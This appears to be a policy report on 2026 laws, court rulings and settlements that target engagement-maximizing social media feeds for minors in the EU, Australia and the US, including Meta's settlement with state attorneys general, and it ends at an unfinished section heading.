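On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices. It would cover every company that deals with consumers, including those too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

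Naming the practice would partly answer the complaint that the existing law is vague. Breaking any of the new digital fairness rules would automatically count as unfair, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so regulators wouldn't have to argue in each case that a practice is unfair. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

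The proposal would also treat the decision to continue using a service as a "transactional decision", a term EU consumer law applies to choices such as whether to buy something. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe this as a clarification of how regulators and courts had come to interpret the old directive. A free app's design could therefore be unlawful if it manipulates people into scrolling for longer, even if they never spend any money.

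However, the main remedy for addictive features may be weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the law would add an off switch for them. In its case against Meta, by contrast, the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. An off switch for infinite scroll might attract more people than Instagram's option to hide like counts did, since some people know they overuse these apps. But most would probably not use it.

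*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) similarly objects, on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission estimates that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, or about €30 per person in the EU. That figure includes the value of lost time but also covers unrelated problems such as subscription traps.

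The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they adopt it as written, companies will have 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

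## Age limits and feed laws for minors

While the EU's proposals await a vote, other governments have passed laws to protect children from engagement-maximizing feeds. Some, like Australia's, set a minimum age for having an account but don't regulate the feed itself. Others, like New York's and California's, let children have accounts but restrict how software selects what they see. None of these laws changes how platforms may rank posts for adults.

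| | Australia's minimum age | New York's SAFE for Kids Act | California's SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Accounts for under-16s, even if parents agree | Without a parent's consent, personalized feeds for under-18s and notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. | Personalized feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent |
| Who must comply | Ten services at first, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and X | Large social media platforms | Services that offer a personalized feed as a significant part of what they do |
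| Penalty | Up to A$49.5 million under the law as passed | Up to $5,000 per violation | Civil action by the state's attorney general |
| Status | In force since December 2025 | Due to start on January 25, 2027; facing a lawsuit | A judge refused to block the feed limits in August 2026; appeal pending |

### Australia's first year

Australian law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, but it doesn't punish children or their parents. In December 2026 Meta reported that it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts since the law took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That exceeds the roughly 1.3 million Australians aged 12 to 15. But a child with an account on both apps counts twice, and one who signs up again after a removal can count again, so we can't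 tell from the total how many children left.

The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reported that eSafety, the online safety regulator, found more than eight in ten teenagers covered by the limit still using social media after three months. The share with an account fell from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Many children were therefore using these services without their own account, which the law does little to prevent. The law may still make the feed less compelling to them, since a recommender has less history to use when nobody is logged in.

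Other surveys had similar results. Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* describes a university study in which more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, through their own, alternative or shared accounts. A commercial survey by Pureprofile put the figure at 78%, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). Only 31% of the children in that survey had ever had a face scan to check their age, and close to half of those said they had passed as older than 16. By the children's own account, face scans caught only about one in six of all those surveyed.

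Pureprofile also found children moving to services that the age limit doesn't cover, such as YouTube Kids and the chat app Discord. Google owns YouTube Kids, so it may have kept some of the time that children stopped spending on YouTube.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts* that the regulator is investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat are complying. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court, where a government lawyer defended the law in November as a modest and justified curb on political expression. The A$49.5 million fine isn't much of a threat by itself, since Meta takes in that much in little more than an hour.

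The first year is a poor test of whether children are better off without social media, because most of them still have it. eSafety is tracking the effects for two years, which may give a better answer. Any loss of revenue is also hard to see, because Australia is too small a market to affect Meta's worldwide growth much.

Other governments are pursuing age limits despite weak compliance in Australia. Smalley counts dozens of countries that have introduced them or are working on them. The UK plans to ban under-16s from social media, a ban has come before the French parliament, and the EU has proposed one for children under 13. Singapore is considering mandatory safeguards for teenagers, including daily time limits, which would restrict use without removing accounts.

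### What the American feed laws restrict

New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act in 2024, but the state's attorney general published the final rules only in July 2026. Platforms will have to establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's consent, before showing them a feed personalized with information about them or their device. Teenagers can still see posts from accounts they follow and results for their searches, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

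Platforms must use outside companies to check ages and can't require a government ID. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes how one such company can estimate age from an email address by checking whether the user has given that address to businesses such as mortgage lenders and utilities.

California's SB 976, also passed in 2024, defines an "addictive feed" as one that recommends users' posts based even partly on information about the person or device. The definition exempts media the user has expressly requested and some kinds of information, such as privacy settings. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child's access to such a feed stops after an hour a day. In September 2026 the state enacted another law barring companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features, according to Law360's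 *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

New York and California restrict personalization, which isn't quite the same as optimizing for engagement. A platform could show every teenager in California the same list of the country's most-watched videos, chosen to maximize viewing, and apparently comply with SB 976. If it ranked videos by how highly each teenager was likely to rate them in a survey, it would need a parent's consent. The law therefore gives companies no reason to replace watch time with a better measure of what young users value.

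SB 976 also has a large gap, because until January 1, 2027, it applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. A company that tried hard to identify children would take on duties that a competitor could avoid by not checking. From that date, companies must follow state regulations for assessing age.

### Whether a feed is speech

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged these laws under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It argues that choosing and ordering posts is expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court accepted this argument as it applies to content moderation, in which a platform removes or demotes posts it disapproves of. But the court left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

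NetChoice first challenged SB 976 as a whole, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. Judge Edward Davila, of the federal court in San Jose, refused to block the feed limits, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him. The appeals judges described a spectrum from feeds that express the platform's own message to feeds that reflect preferences inferred from users' behaviour. Placing a particular feed on that spectrum requires evidence about how it works, so the companies would have to bring their own cases.

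The state lost on some provisions. Davila had blocked default limits on children's access and notifications at certain hours. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, the appeals court also blocked a rule that would have let parents hide like counts, because the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, and Davila denied all three a preliminary injunction (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies argued that recommending a post tells the user, in effect, "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that a company doesn't decide what is interesting when it leaves that to a model of the user's past behaviour. On this reasoning, the recommendations don't express the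 company's own opinion of the content, and the feed is "merely a mirror" of the interests that users already seem to have.

The companies pointed out that people design these systems and choose their objectives, including maximizing engagement. Davila thought that setting such an objective was not in itself expressive. YouTube's vice president of engineering described its recommender as "optimized for long-term user satisfaction," but this didn't help the companies' argument either, because the satisfaction is still the user's.

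Davila's ruling depends on separating moderation from personalization, which is harder than the cat example suggests. When YouTube demotes borderline videos, its own view of the content affects what it recommends to each person. Davila replied that SB 976 leaves platforms free to enforce their content rules, and that some moderation doesn't turn the whole feed into speech. This is reasonable for a feed that ranks mostly by predicted behaviour, but it would be less convincing if a company gave much more weight to its own judgments of quality.

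If higher courts adopt this reasoning, the platforms that rely most purely on engagement will have the weakest constitutional defence against feed laws. The law would then penalize them for optimizing heavily for engagement, but only where a legislature has passed such a law.

Critics also object on behalf of teenagers. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that SB 976 stops young people from relying on recommendations to find other people's speech. Davila noted that they can still search for it. But searching helps only if they already know roughly what to look for, so the law still places some burden on them.

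The three companies have appealed, and California filed its defence of the law in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Davila wrote that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

In New York, NetChoice sued on November 23, 2026 to stop the SAFE for Kids rules before they take effect. It says that the age checks would burden adults and that minors could lose access to information. New York is in a different federal circuit, so its judges don't have to follow the California decisions. The limit on night-time notifications may be more vulnerable than the feed limits, since Davila blocked a similar notification rule in California but left the feed limits there in place.

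### The Kids Online Safety Act

A federal law could replace some of this state-by-state litigation. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features don't cause certain harms to minors, including compulsive use, and to let minors opt out of personalized recommendations. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2025. A House version from December 2025 dropped the duty of care and would have overridden related state laws, so it could have weakened the rules in New York and California.

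Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reported that nearly every state attorney general was urging Congress in November 2026 to pass stronger protections for minors. Democrats won both houses in that month's elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The Senate vote suggests that the principle has broad support in both parties, so the harder questions are whether the House will accept a duty of care and whether states can keep stricter laws.

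### The cost when adults' feeds stay the same

A feed law's direct effect on a platform depends on how much of its use comes from minors:

share of total time lost = minors' share of time × share of minors the law reaches × cut in their time

Suppose minors account for 10% of the time people spend on an app. Half of them get a parent's consent or pass as adults, and the rest get a chronological feed and use the app 20% less, as people did in the 2020 Facebook experiment. Total time on the app would fall by 1%. An age limit that removed one in five minors would reduce it by 2%.

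Age checks could cause a larger loss than the restrictions on children. If one in ten adults refused to prove their age and cut their use by 20%, the same app would lose another 1.8%. Checks that need only an email address would reduce this loss, so companies have a strong reason to make the checks as easy as possible.

*Stop CA's Toxic Feeds Bill*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, cites an internal Facebook test in which people with chronological feeds hid 50% more posts but scrolled for longer and saw more advertisements. The group meant this as a criticism of chronological feeds, but it also suggests that requiring them might not reduce revenue. The test was probably the ten-day one from 2018, in which total time on Facebook had already begun to fall, so the extra advertising might not have lasted.

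In August 2026 Davila refused to suspend SB 976 during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would do them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies may still lose money by complying, but the larger risk to them is probably in the future. If heavy use in adolescence creates lasting habits, a law that reduces it could also reduce the time those users spend on the platforms as adults.

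### When every rival must comply

A law that binds every large platform should reduce the disadvantage of complying, because teenagers can't switch to a more engaging feed as some people did in the 2020 experiment. It could even leave all the platforms better off, as the shared cap does in Ichihashi and Kim's model.

Australia's first year suggests that a shared rule doesn't remove the disadvantage of complying if companies enforce it unevenly. A platform that checks ages carefully will lose children to one that accepts a false birthday, and every covered platform loses some to apps the law doesn't cover. Because the maximum fine is small and most under-16s are still online, the company that complies best may lose the most users, at least until the regulator makes lax enforcement expensive.

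Even perfect enforcement would affect some platforms more than others. TikTok depends heavily on its For You feed and has little else to offer a teenager who can't get personalized recommendations. Snapchat would lose less because many people use it mainly to message friends. A feed law could therefore do the most harm to the company that relies most on engagement ranking, unless parents readily consent. They may well, because children are likely to ask most insistently for the app that best holds their attention.

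## The American trials and settlements of 2026

While Meta, TikTok and Google were fighting the new feed laws, states and families were suing them under much older laws on negligence and consumer protection. Juries ruled against Meta twice in March 2026, and in August it settled with nearly every US state.

### Getting past Section 230

A few years earlier, most of these cases would probably have failed before trial. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a teenager developed an eating disorder after watching dieting videos and sued Instagram over them, a judge would usually dismiss the case because other people had made the videos.

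The plaintiffs of 2026 sued over the companies' own conduct. According to Fortune (2026), the states accused Meta of building features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes and appearance-altering filters to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities and maximize engagement. Meta designed these features, and they work the same way whatever users post. The states also accused Meta of concealing its research findings on depression, anxiety and body image among young users. Section 230 is a poor defence against that claim, because a company's assurances to parents are its own statements.

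The technology newsletter Platformer at first expected judges to throw out the states' lawsuit, but later observed that judges and juries were starting to accept that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects harmful design.

The argument is harder to apply to the recommender. Infinite scroll holds people only if the next post interests them, and choosing that post is close to what a publisher does. But the companies have weakened their position by arguing that ranking is their own expression when they challenge feed laws, and that the content belongs to someone else when they face injury claims. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used the first argument against TikTok, holding in *Anderson v. TikTok* that the app's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so not protected by Section 230. Other courts have interpreted Section 230's protection more broadly. Features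 around the feed are therefore safer targets than the ranking itself, which may help explain why the settlements of 2026 restrict time and notifications much more than ranking.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded almost $6 million to one plaintiff, according to QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026). TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* identifies the plaintiff as K.G.M. and reports that the jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Meta's share is therefore about $4.2 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The verdict is under appeal.

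The case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Thousands of other suits are pending, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). If 1,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $6 billion. That is only a rough guide, because each plaintiff must prove that the design, rather than something else in their life, caused the harm.

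A second Los Angeles bellwether never reached a verdict. Snap settled with two plaintiffs on November 2, during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported. Meta, TikTok and YouTube's parent, Alphabet, had already settled similar claims, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. Settling one case at a time spares the companies another public airing of their documents, but it leaves open whether other juries would rule as the first one did. It also makes the K.G.M. appeal more important, because a ruling there on Section 230 could affect many of the remaining cases.

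School districts have also sued. Their claims and those of individual users remain open in the federal litigation because Meta's settlement resolved only the states' claims.

### New Mexico's case

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating New Mexico's consumer protection law. The state had sued in December 2023, arguing that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements had exposed children to harms including sexual exploitation. In the second phase of the trial, which dealt with a claim of public nuisance, the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to Meta's platforms. The New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case, puts the total at $942 million and says that it includes five years of mitigation. (The $25 billion penalty that New Mexico won from Meta in 2026 came from a separate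 privacy case.)

New Mexico's case is weaker evidence that courts punish engagement optimization than the Los Angeles verdict is. Strangers can use an app to approach children even if its feed is chronological. A recommender that suggests accounts to follow may make this easier, but the remedy would be to change whom it connects rather than how strongly it optimizes for engagement.

### Does social media make teenagers ill?

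The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two platforms had harmed one person. Researchers have mostly studied whether social media harms young people on average, and they disagree.

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Facebook's early years, when the site opened to American colleges one after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as losing a job does. Students didn't choose when their college got Facebook, so the result is unlikely to be due to unhappy people using it more. The most likely cause, according to the paper, was that students compared themselves with others.

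Experiments in which people leave social media give similar results. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) studied people who were paid to quit one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 US election. On average, emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The Instagram gain came mainly from women under 25. All the participants were adults, though, and leaving Facebook may help more than usual during an election campaign.

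On the other side, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt object that this measure combines social media with harmless activities such as watching television, and so hides a stronger link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. But that link could exist because depressed girls spend more time online. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. It still recommended safer design, because it thought social media probably harmed some young people.

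These findings conflict less than they appear to in public debate. If an app made 5% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the deactivation experiment found. The average would be the same if every user were very slightly worse off. A jury that hears detailed evidence about one teenager may have good reason to find serious harm even if the average effect is tiny. But because that evidence concerns one teenager, the verdict is weak evidence of how many others the app has harmed.

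None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking by engagement. Facebook reached most of those colleges before it had a News Feed, and deactivating an account removes friends' photographs as well as strangers' videos. The evidence is better for sleep than for mental illness. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) considered blocking the apps overnight well supported, because lost sleep is a major consequence of using them, but was less certain about other proposed restrictions.

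### Four states go to trial

The largest case began in 2023, when a group of states sued Meta in federal court in northern California. Besides the claims about design and deception, they accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids. On August 18, 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the case to trial in Oakland. The news site Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that the four states were expected to seek close to $200 billion in civil penalties.

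On August 25 the states' lawyers questioned Francesco Fogu, a director of product design at Instagram, about slides he had co-written in 2023 on how the company responded to regulation. One read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu did not remember writing it, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The sentence could describe an isolated decision about a minor rule, but it is also consistent with treating fines as a business expense.

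Meta settled the next morning but denied the allegations. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

The sum Meta accepted is only partly a price for maximizing engagement, because it also settles a claim about young children's data. Platformer thought the states' evidence for that claim was especially strong, and Meta would have had reason to settle it even if its feed had been chronological. As far as the states' announcements show, the agreement doesn't assign a separate sum to each kind of claim.

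### Who settled, and for how much

Reports of the settlement differ on the number of parties and the sum, mostly because Texas made its own deal with Meta on the same day. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) separates the two agreements.

| Payment | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed, over ten years | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | About $12.1 billion |
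| Only if Meta's rivals are bound too | The same | About $5 billion |
| Texas settlement | Texas | More than $1 billion |
| Total | | About $18 billion |

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the 51 attorneys general in the main agreement, including those of the territories of Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Adding Texas makes 52, the number in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), although the summary attached to the same page gives 51. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) also counts 52, but it leaves out Texas and includes Guam, which isn't on California's list. Much smaller numbers, such as the 27 states in MLex's summary, seem to cover only states with claims in the federal case.

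Florida and New Mexico stayed out altogether. New Mexico already had its own judgment, and Florida is still suing.

### What the judgment requires

The main restrictions apply to users aged 13 to 17. Two of them become stricter if Meta's rivals are also bound.

| | At first | If rivals are bound |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, Facebook and Instagram combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

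Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also pause a teenager's session after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Notifications are off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. Direct messages are exempt from both limits, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the daily one. A teenager who has used up two hours of Reels can therefore still watch long videos, which gives Meta a reason to offer more of them.

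A time limit affects only people who would have exceeded it. If five of ten teenagers used Meta's apps for 1 hour a day, three for 2.5 hours and two for 5 hours, their combined use would be 22.5 hours. A two-hour limit would cut that by one third, to 15 hours, and a one-hour limit would cut it to 10. If teenagers accounted for 10% of the time people spend on Meta's apps, the two-hour limit would reduce total time on the apps by about 3%. The reduction would be smaller if parents lifted the limit or teenagers passed as adults.

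The limit also makes a more engaging feed worth less to Meta, because better predictions can't add any minutes once a teenager has reached two hours. Meta would still gain by keeping lighter users on the feed for longer and by showing more advertisements in the time the limit allows.

The ranking itself changes much less. Within four months, Meta must offer teenagers a non-personalized feed that shows posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. Teenagers must be able to reach the setting in three taps or swipes, and they can also turn off autoplay. But the personalized feed remains the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, cites internal Meta data showing that some of the company's optional safety tools were adopted by fewer than 2% of users. If 2% of teenagers chose the chronological feed and used the apps 20% less, as adults did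 in the 2020 experiment, total teenage use would fall by only 0.4%.

The same reluctance to change settings should make the daily limit more effective. A parent can lift the limit only by linking an account to the teenager's through Meta's supervision tool, and the institute reports that less than 1% of young American users were enrolled. But enrollment could rise quickly, because teenagers who want more time now have a reason to ask their parents to sign up.

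Other terms deal with social comparison. Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. If early Facebook made college students unhappy because of social comparison, these terms may help, although they don't change the ranking.

### Checking ages and auditing Meta

The limits for teenagers depend on identifying them. Meta has a year to start estimating the age of every user in the states that settled, using outside products or its own software. The outside products may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. For Meta's own software, the maximum error rates are 14% and 7% in the first year and 10% and 5% in the second.

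These error rates leave out people who deliberately fool the system, so Meta could meet the standard and still miss many teenagers. Meta must also limit repeated attempts and recheck users whose behaviour suggests they were misclassified. Australia's first year suggests this could be the hardest part.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* describes the settlement's audits in detail (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will choose an independent auditor, who gets access to staff, raw data and internal documents and can report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to fix any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers may not learn whether the measures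 work. The audits last five years, although EFF says the whole settlement lasts ten.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wanted the settlement to require measurable results. Without such a requirement, Meta could comply by offering every setting in the agreement, even if teenagers were no better off.

### What it leaves alone

Meta can keep infinite scroll. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out this omission to Bansal and Hendrix and said Meta had optimized its apps for maximum engagement and profitability instead of designing them with anyone's health in mind. Meta can also keep the weights in its ranking score, and the main terms don't require it to give teenagers' survey answers more weight than their viewing time. Adults get no new controls over their feeds.

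The European Commission's demands on Meta go further than the American limits, since they cover both infinite scroll and ranking. But the Commission's case is unfinished, while the American limits are already enforceable in court. Meta has to stop showing teenagers in California their feed after two hours, though the feed may be as compelling as before.

Critics disagree about whether the settlement is too weak or too strong. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". In an interview with Fortune (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the agreement weaker than what New Mexico had won. New Mexico did win more money per resident. Its $942 million comes to roughly $450 per resident, while California's guaranteed $1.5 billion comes to about $38, or $54 if it gets the full $2.1 billion. But the New Mexico case concerned sexual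 exploitation as well as overuse, and a state that goes to trial may win nothing or lose its award on appeal. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, adds that a settlement is a compromise and seldom satisfies advocacy groups.

EFF objects that the settlement goes too far. To find the teenagers, Meta has to assess everyone, which makes it harder to use the apps anonymously. New users whose age Meta hasn't checked after 14 days get teenage restrictions, though those who say they are adults get a different set. The agreement also limits how many minors Meta may mistake for adults but sets no limit on the opposite mistake, so the company has a reason to restrict adults when in doubt. Adults can appeal only after Meta has misclassified them.

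EFF also criticizes parental supervision because parents who can lift a time limit can also see the usernames of their child's contacts and of people who message the child. A gay teenager who hasn't told their parents might lose a good deal of privacy in exchange for an extra hour of Instagram. And because states can enforce Meta's rules on age-appropriate content, EFF fears that an attorney general could press the company to hide information about abortion or sexual health. That hasn't happened yet, but Meta has previously used its rule on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication.

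Supporters emphasize that Meta now has legal duties instead of promises. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the outcome proved that "the prospect of paying real money works." Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, said young people had wanted these protections for years. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that a voluntary settlement avoids the First Amendment objections that have led courts to block similar laws. A court stopped Virginia's one-hour daily limit, for example.

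Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, argues in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) that private settlements let states impose rules that would be unconstitutional as laws, without giving the users they affect a chance to object. The companies can waive their own rights, but the teenagers and adults who read and post on the apps also have speech rights, and they weren't parties to the settlements.

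### Why Meta might pay to restrain its rivals

Meta's additional $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting "substantively equivalent obligations" and making comparable payments. Expert Institute, which serves lawyers, reports that Meta described the required payment as at least $5.3 billion from each company. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap in the condition, but the privacy group EPIC says the money depends on TikTok and YouTube.

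Meta said it offered more money in exchange for stricter limits on itself because restricted teenagers "simply move to another" app. A simplified example with one rival shows how such switching could make the offer worthwhile. The figures are invented ten-year profits from teenagers, in billions of dollars, before any payments to the states. The figures for limits on both platforms account for the stricter one-hour limit.

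| | Rival has no limits | Rival has limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta has no limits | Meta 20, rival 20 | Meta 26, rival 10 |
| Meta has limits | Meta 10, rival 26 | Meta 17, rival 17 |

Without a court order, each company earns more by refusing limits, whatever the other does. But the judgment already imposes limits on Meta, so its profit is 10 if its rival has none and 17 if its rival is limited too. Meta would therefore gain 7 from having its rival limited, more than the 5 it would have to pay.

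The rival has the opposite incentive. Accepting limits would cut its profit from 26 to 17, and it would also have to pay the states about 5. It should refuse unless it expects to lose at least 14 by fighting the states in court.

Platformer called the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and both end up worse off. The example isn't quite one, because the companies earn more when neither has limits than when both do. It would become one if lawsuits cost each company more than 3 for continuing without limits.

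The result also depends on the assumption that Meta would earn 17 with both platforms bound. Meta's daily limit would fall from two hours to one, so it would lose time from its heaviest teenage users just as its rivals became less attractive. If Meta earned only 13, the gain of 3 would not cover the payment of 5, and Meta would need another reason to agree to the clause. It might expect teenagers who stay with Instagram to keep using it as adults, or want its rivals to bear the same cost. It may also have thought the clause unlikely to take effect, in which case the clause let the states announce a larger sum at little cost to Meta.

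The clause gives the states a strong reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller calculates that each attorney general would get about $235 million on average without the contingent money and $333 million with it. She calls that money a bounty that a corporation pays officials to impose rules on its competitors, and she found no precedent for it. The states have a conflict of interest even if the rules are good, because a state might settle with TikTok on terms that satisfy Meta's contract rather than ones that suit TikTok's own risks. But a limit on one company is easier to evade, as Meta says, and the states had been suing several of these companies anyway.

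Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, defended the agreement as a possible standard for the industry, according to Fox Business' *Meta’s $18B settlement sends warning to Big Tech, Tennessee AG says*.

### TikTok's deal with Alabama

TikTok soon reached a different kind of settlement with Alabama, which had sued it in 2025. The two sides settled on September 25, 2026, just before trial. ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) reported that the settlement includes a payment of at least $100 million and some new safety features for teenagers. Keller gives the full terms of payment.

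| | Meta and 51 attorneys general | TikTok and Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | About $12.1 billion | $116.2 million |
| Contingent | About $5 billion | $183.8 million |
| Condition | Meta's competitors accept similar limits and payments | Enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok |
| Stricter limits for the company if the condition is met? | Yes | Not among the terms Keller reports |

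Alabama would get $300 million if the condition were met, more than two and a half times its first payment. This gives it a reason to persuade other states to settle with TikTok. Unlike Meta, which pays states to help bind its competitors, TikTok is paying a single state to help end the company's legal troubles.

TikTok's promises about its product look similar to Meta's and sometimes use identical language, but Keller judges them pretty weak by comparison. If other states accepted the same terms, Meta could argue that TikTok's obligations weren't "substantively equivalent" to its own and refuse to pay the extra $5 billion. Alabama is a party to both agreements, so by helping TikTok settle cheaply it would gain money but could lose a share of Meta's contingent payment. Other states that signed with Meta have no such bonus from TikTok, so they may hold out for stricter terms.

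Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reported that the settlement could force Meta's biggest competitors to reshape their apps. But by early December 2026, YouTube, TikTok and Snap did not appear to have accepted Meta's terms. TikTok had settled with only one state, and Snap's November settlements were with private plaintiffs. Until TikTok and YouTube accept Meta's terms, a teenager who reaches Instagram's two-hour limit can switch to either of them.

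## Penalties set against earnings

The largest court-ordered penalty against Meta, New Mexico's $25 billion in October 2026, mainly concerned privacy. The total that courts and regulators have demanded from platforms therefore overstates how much they lost by maximizing engagement. The table lists the main cases, with revenue and net profit in billions of dollars. Meta's 2026 figures cover nine months and ByteDance's cover six.

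| Case and conduct | Penalty | Date | Status in December 2026 | Company's revenue; profit that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC against Facebook: privacy | $5 billion | 2019 | Paid | 70.7; 18.5 |
| Texas against Meta: facial recognition data | $1.4 billion | 2024 | Settled | 164.5; 62.4 |
| EU against X: badges, advertising archive, data access | €120 million | December 2025 | Imposed | Not public |
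| Los Angeles jury: negligent design | $6 million, of which Meta owes 70% | March 2026 | Under appeal | Meta: 181.7; 52.5 |
| New Mexico against Meta: child safety | $942 million | March and August 2026 | Meta has vowed to appeal | 181.7; 52.5 |
| States against Meta: design, deception, children's data | $12.7 billion, plus $5.3 billion if rivals are bound | August 2026 | Settled, payable over ten years | 181.7; 52.5 |
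| Alabama against TikTok: design | $116 million, plus $184 million if other states settle | September 2026 | Settled | ByteDance: 120; 20 |
| New Mexico against Meta: privacy | $25 billion | October 2026 | Meta plans to appeal | 181.7; 52.5 |
| EU against Meta: addictive design | Up to about $12 billion | No decision yet | Threatened | 181.7; 52.5 |
| EU against TikTok: addictive design and rabbit holes | Up to about $11 billion | No decision yet | Threatened | ByteDance: 120; 20 |

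### What the penalties punished

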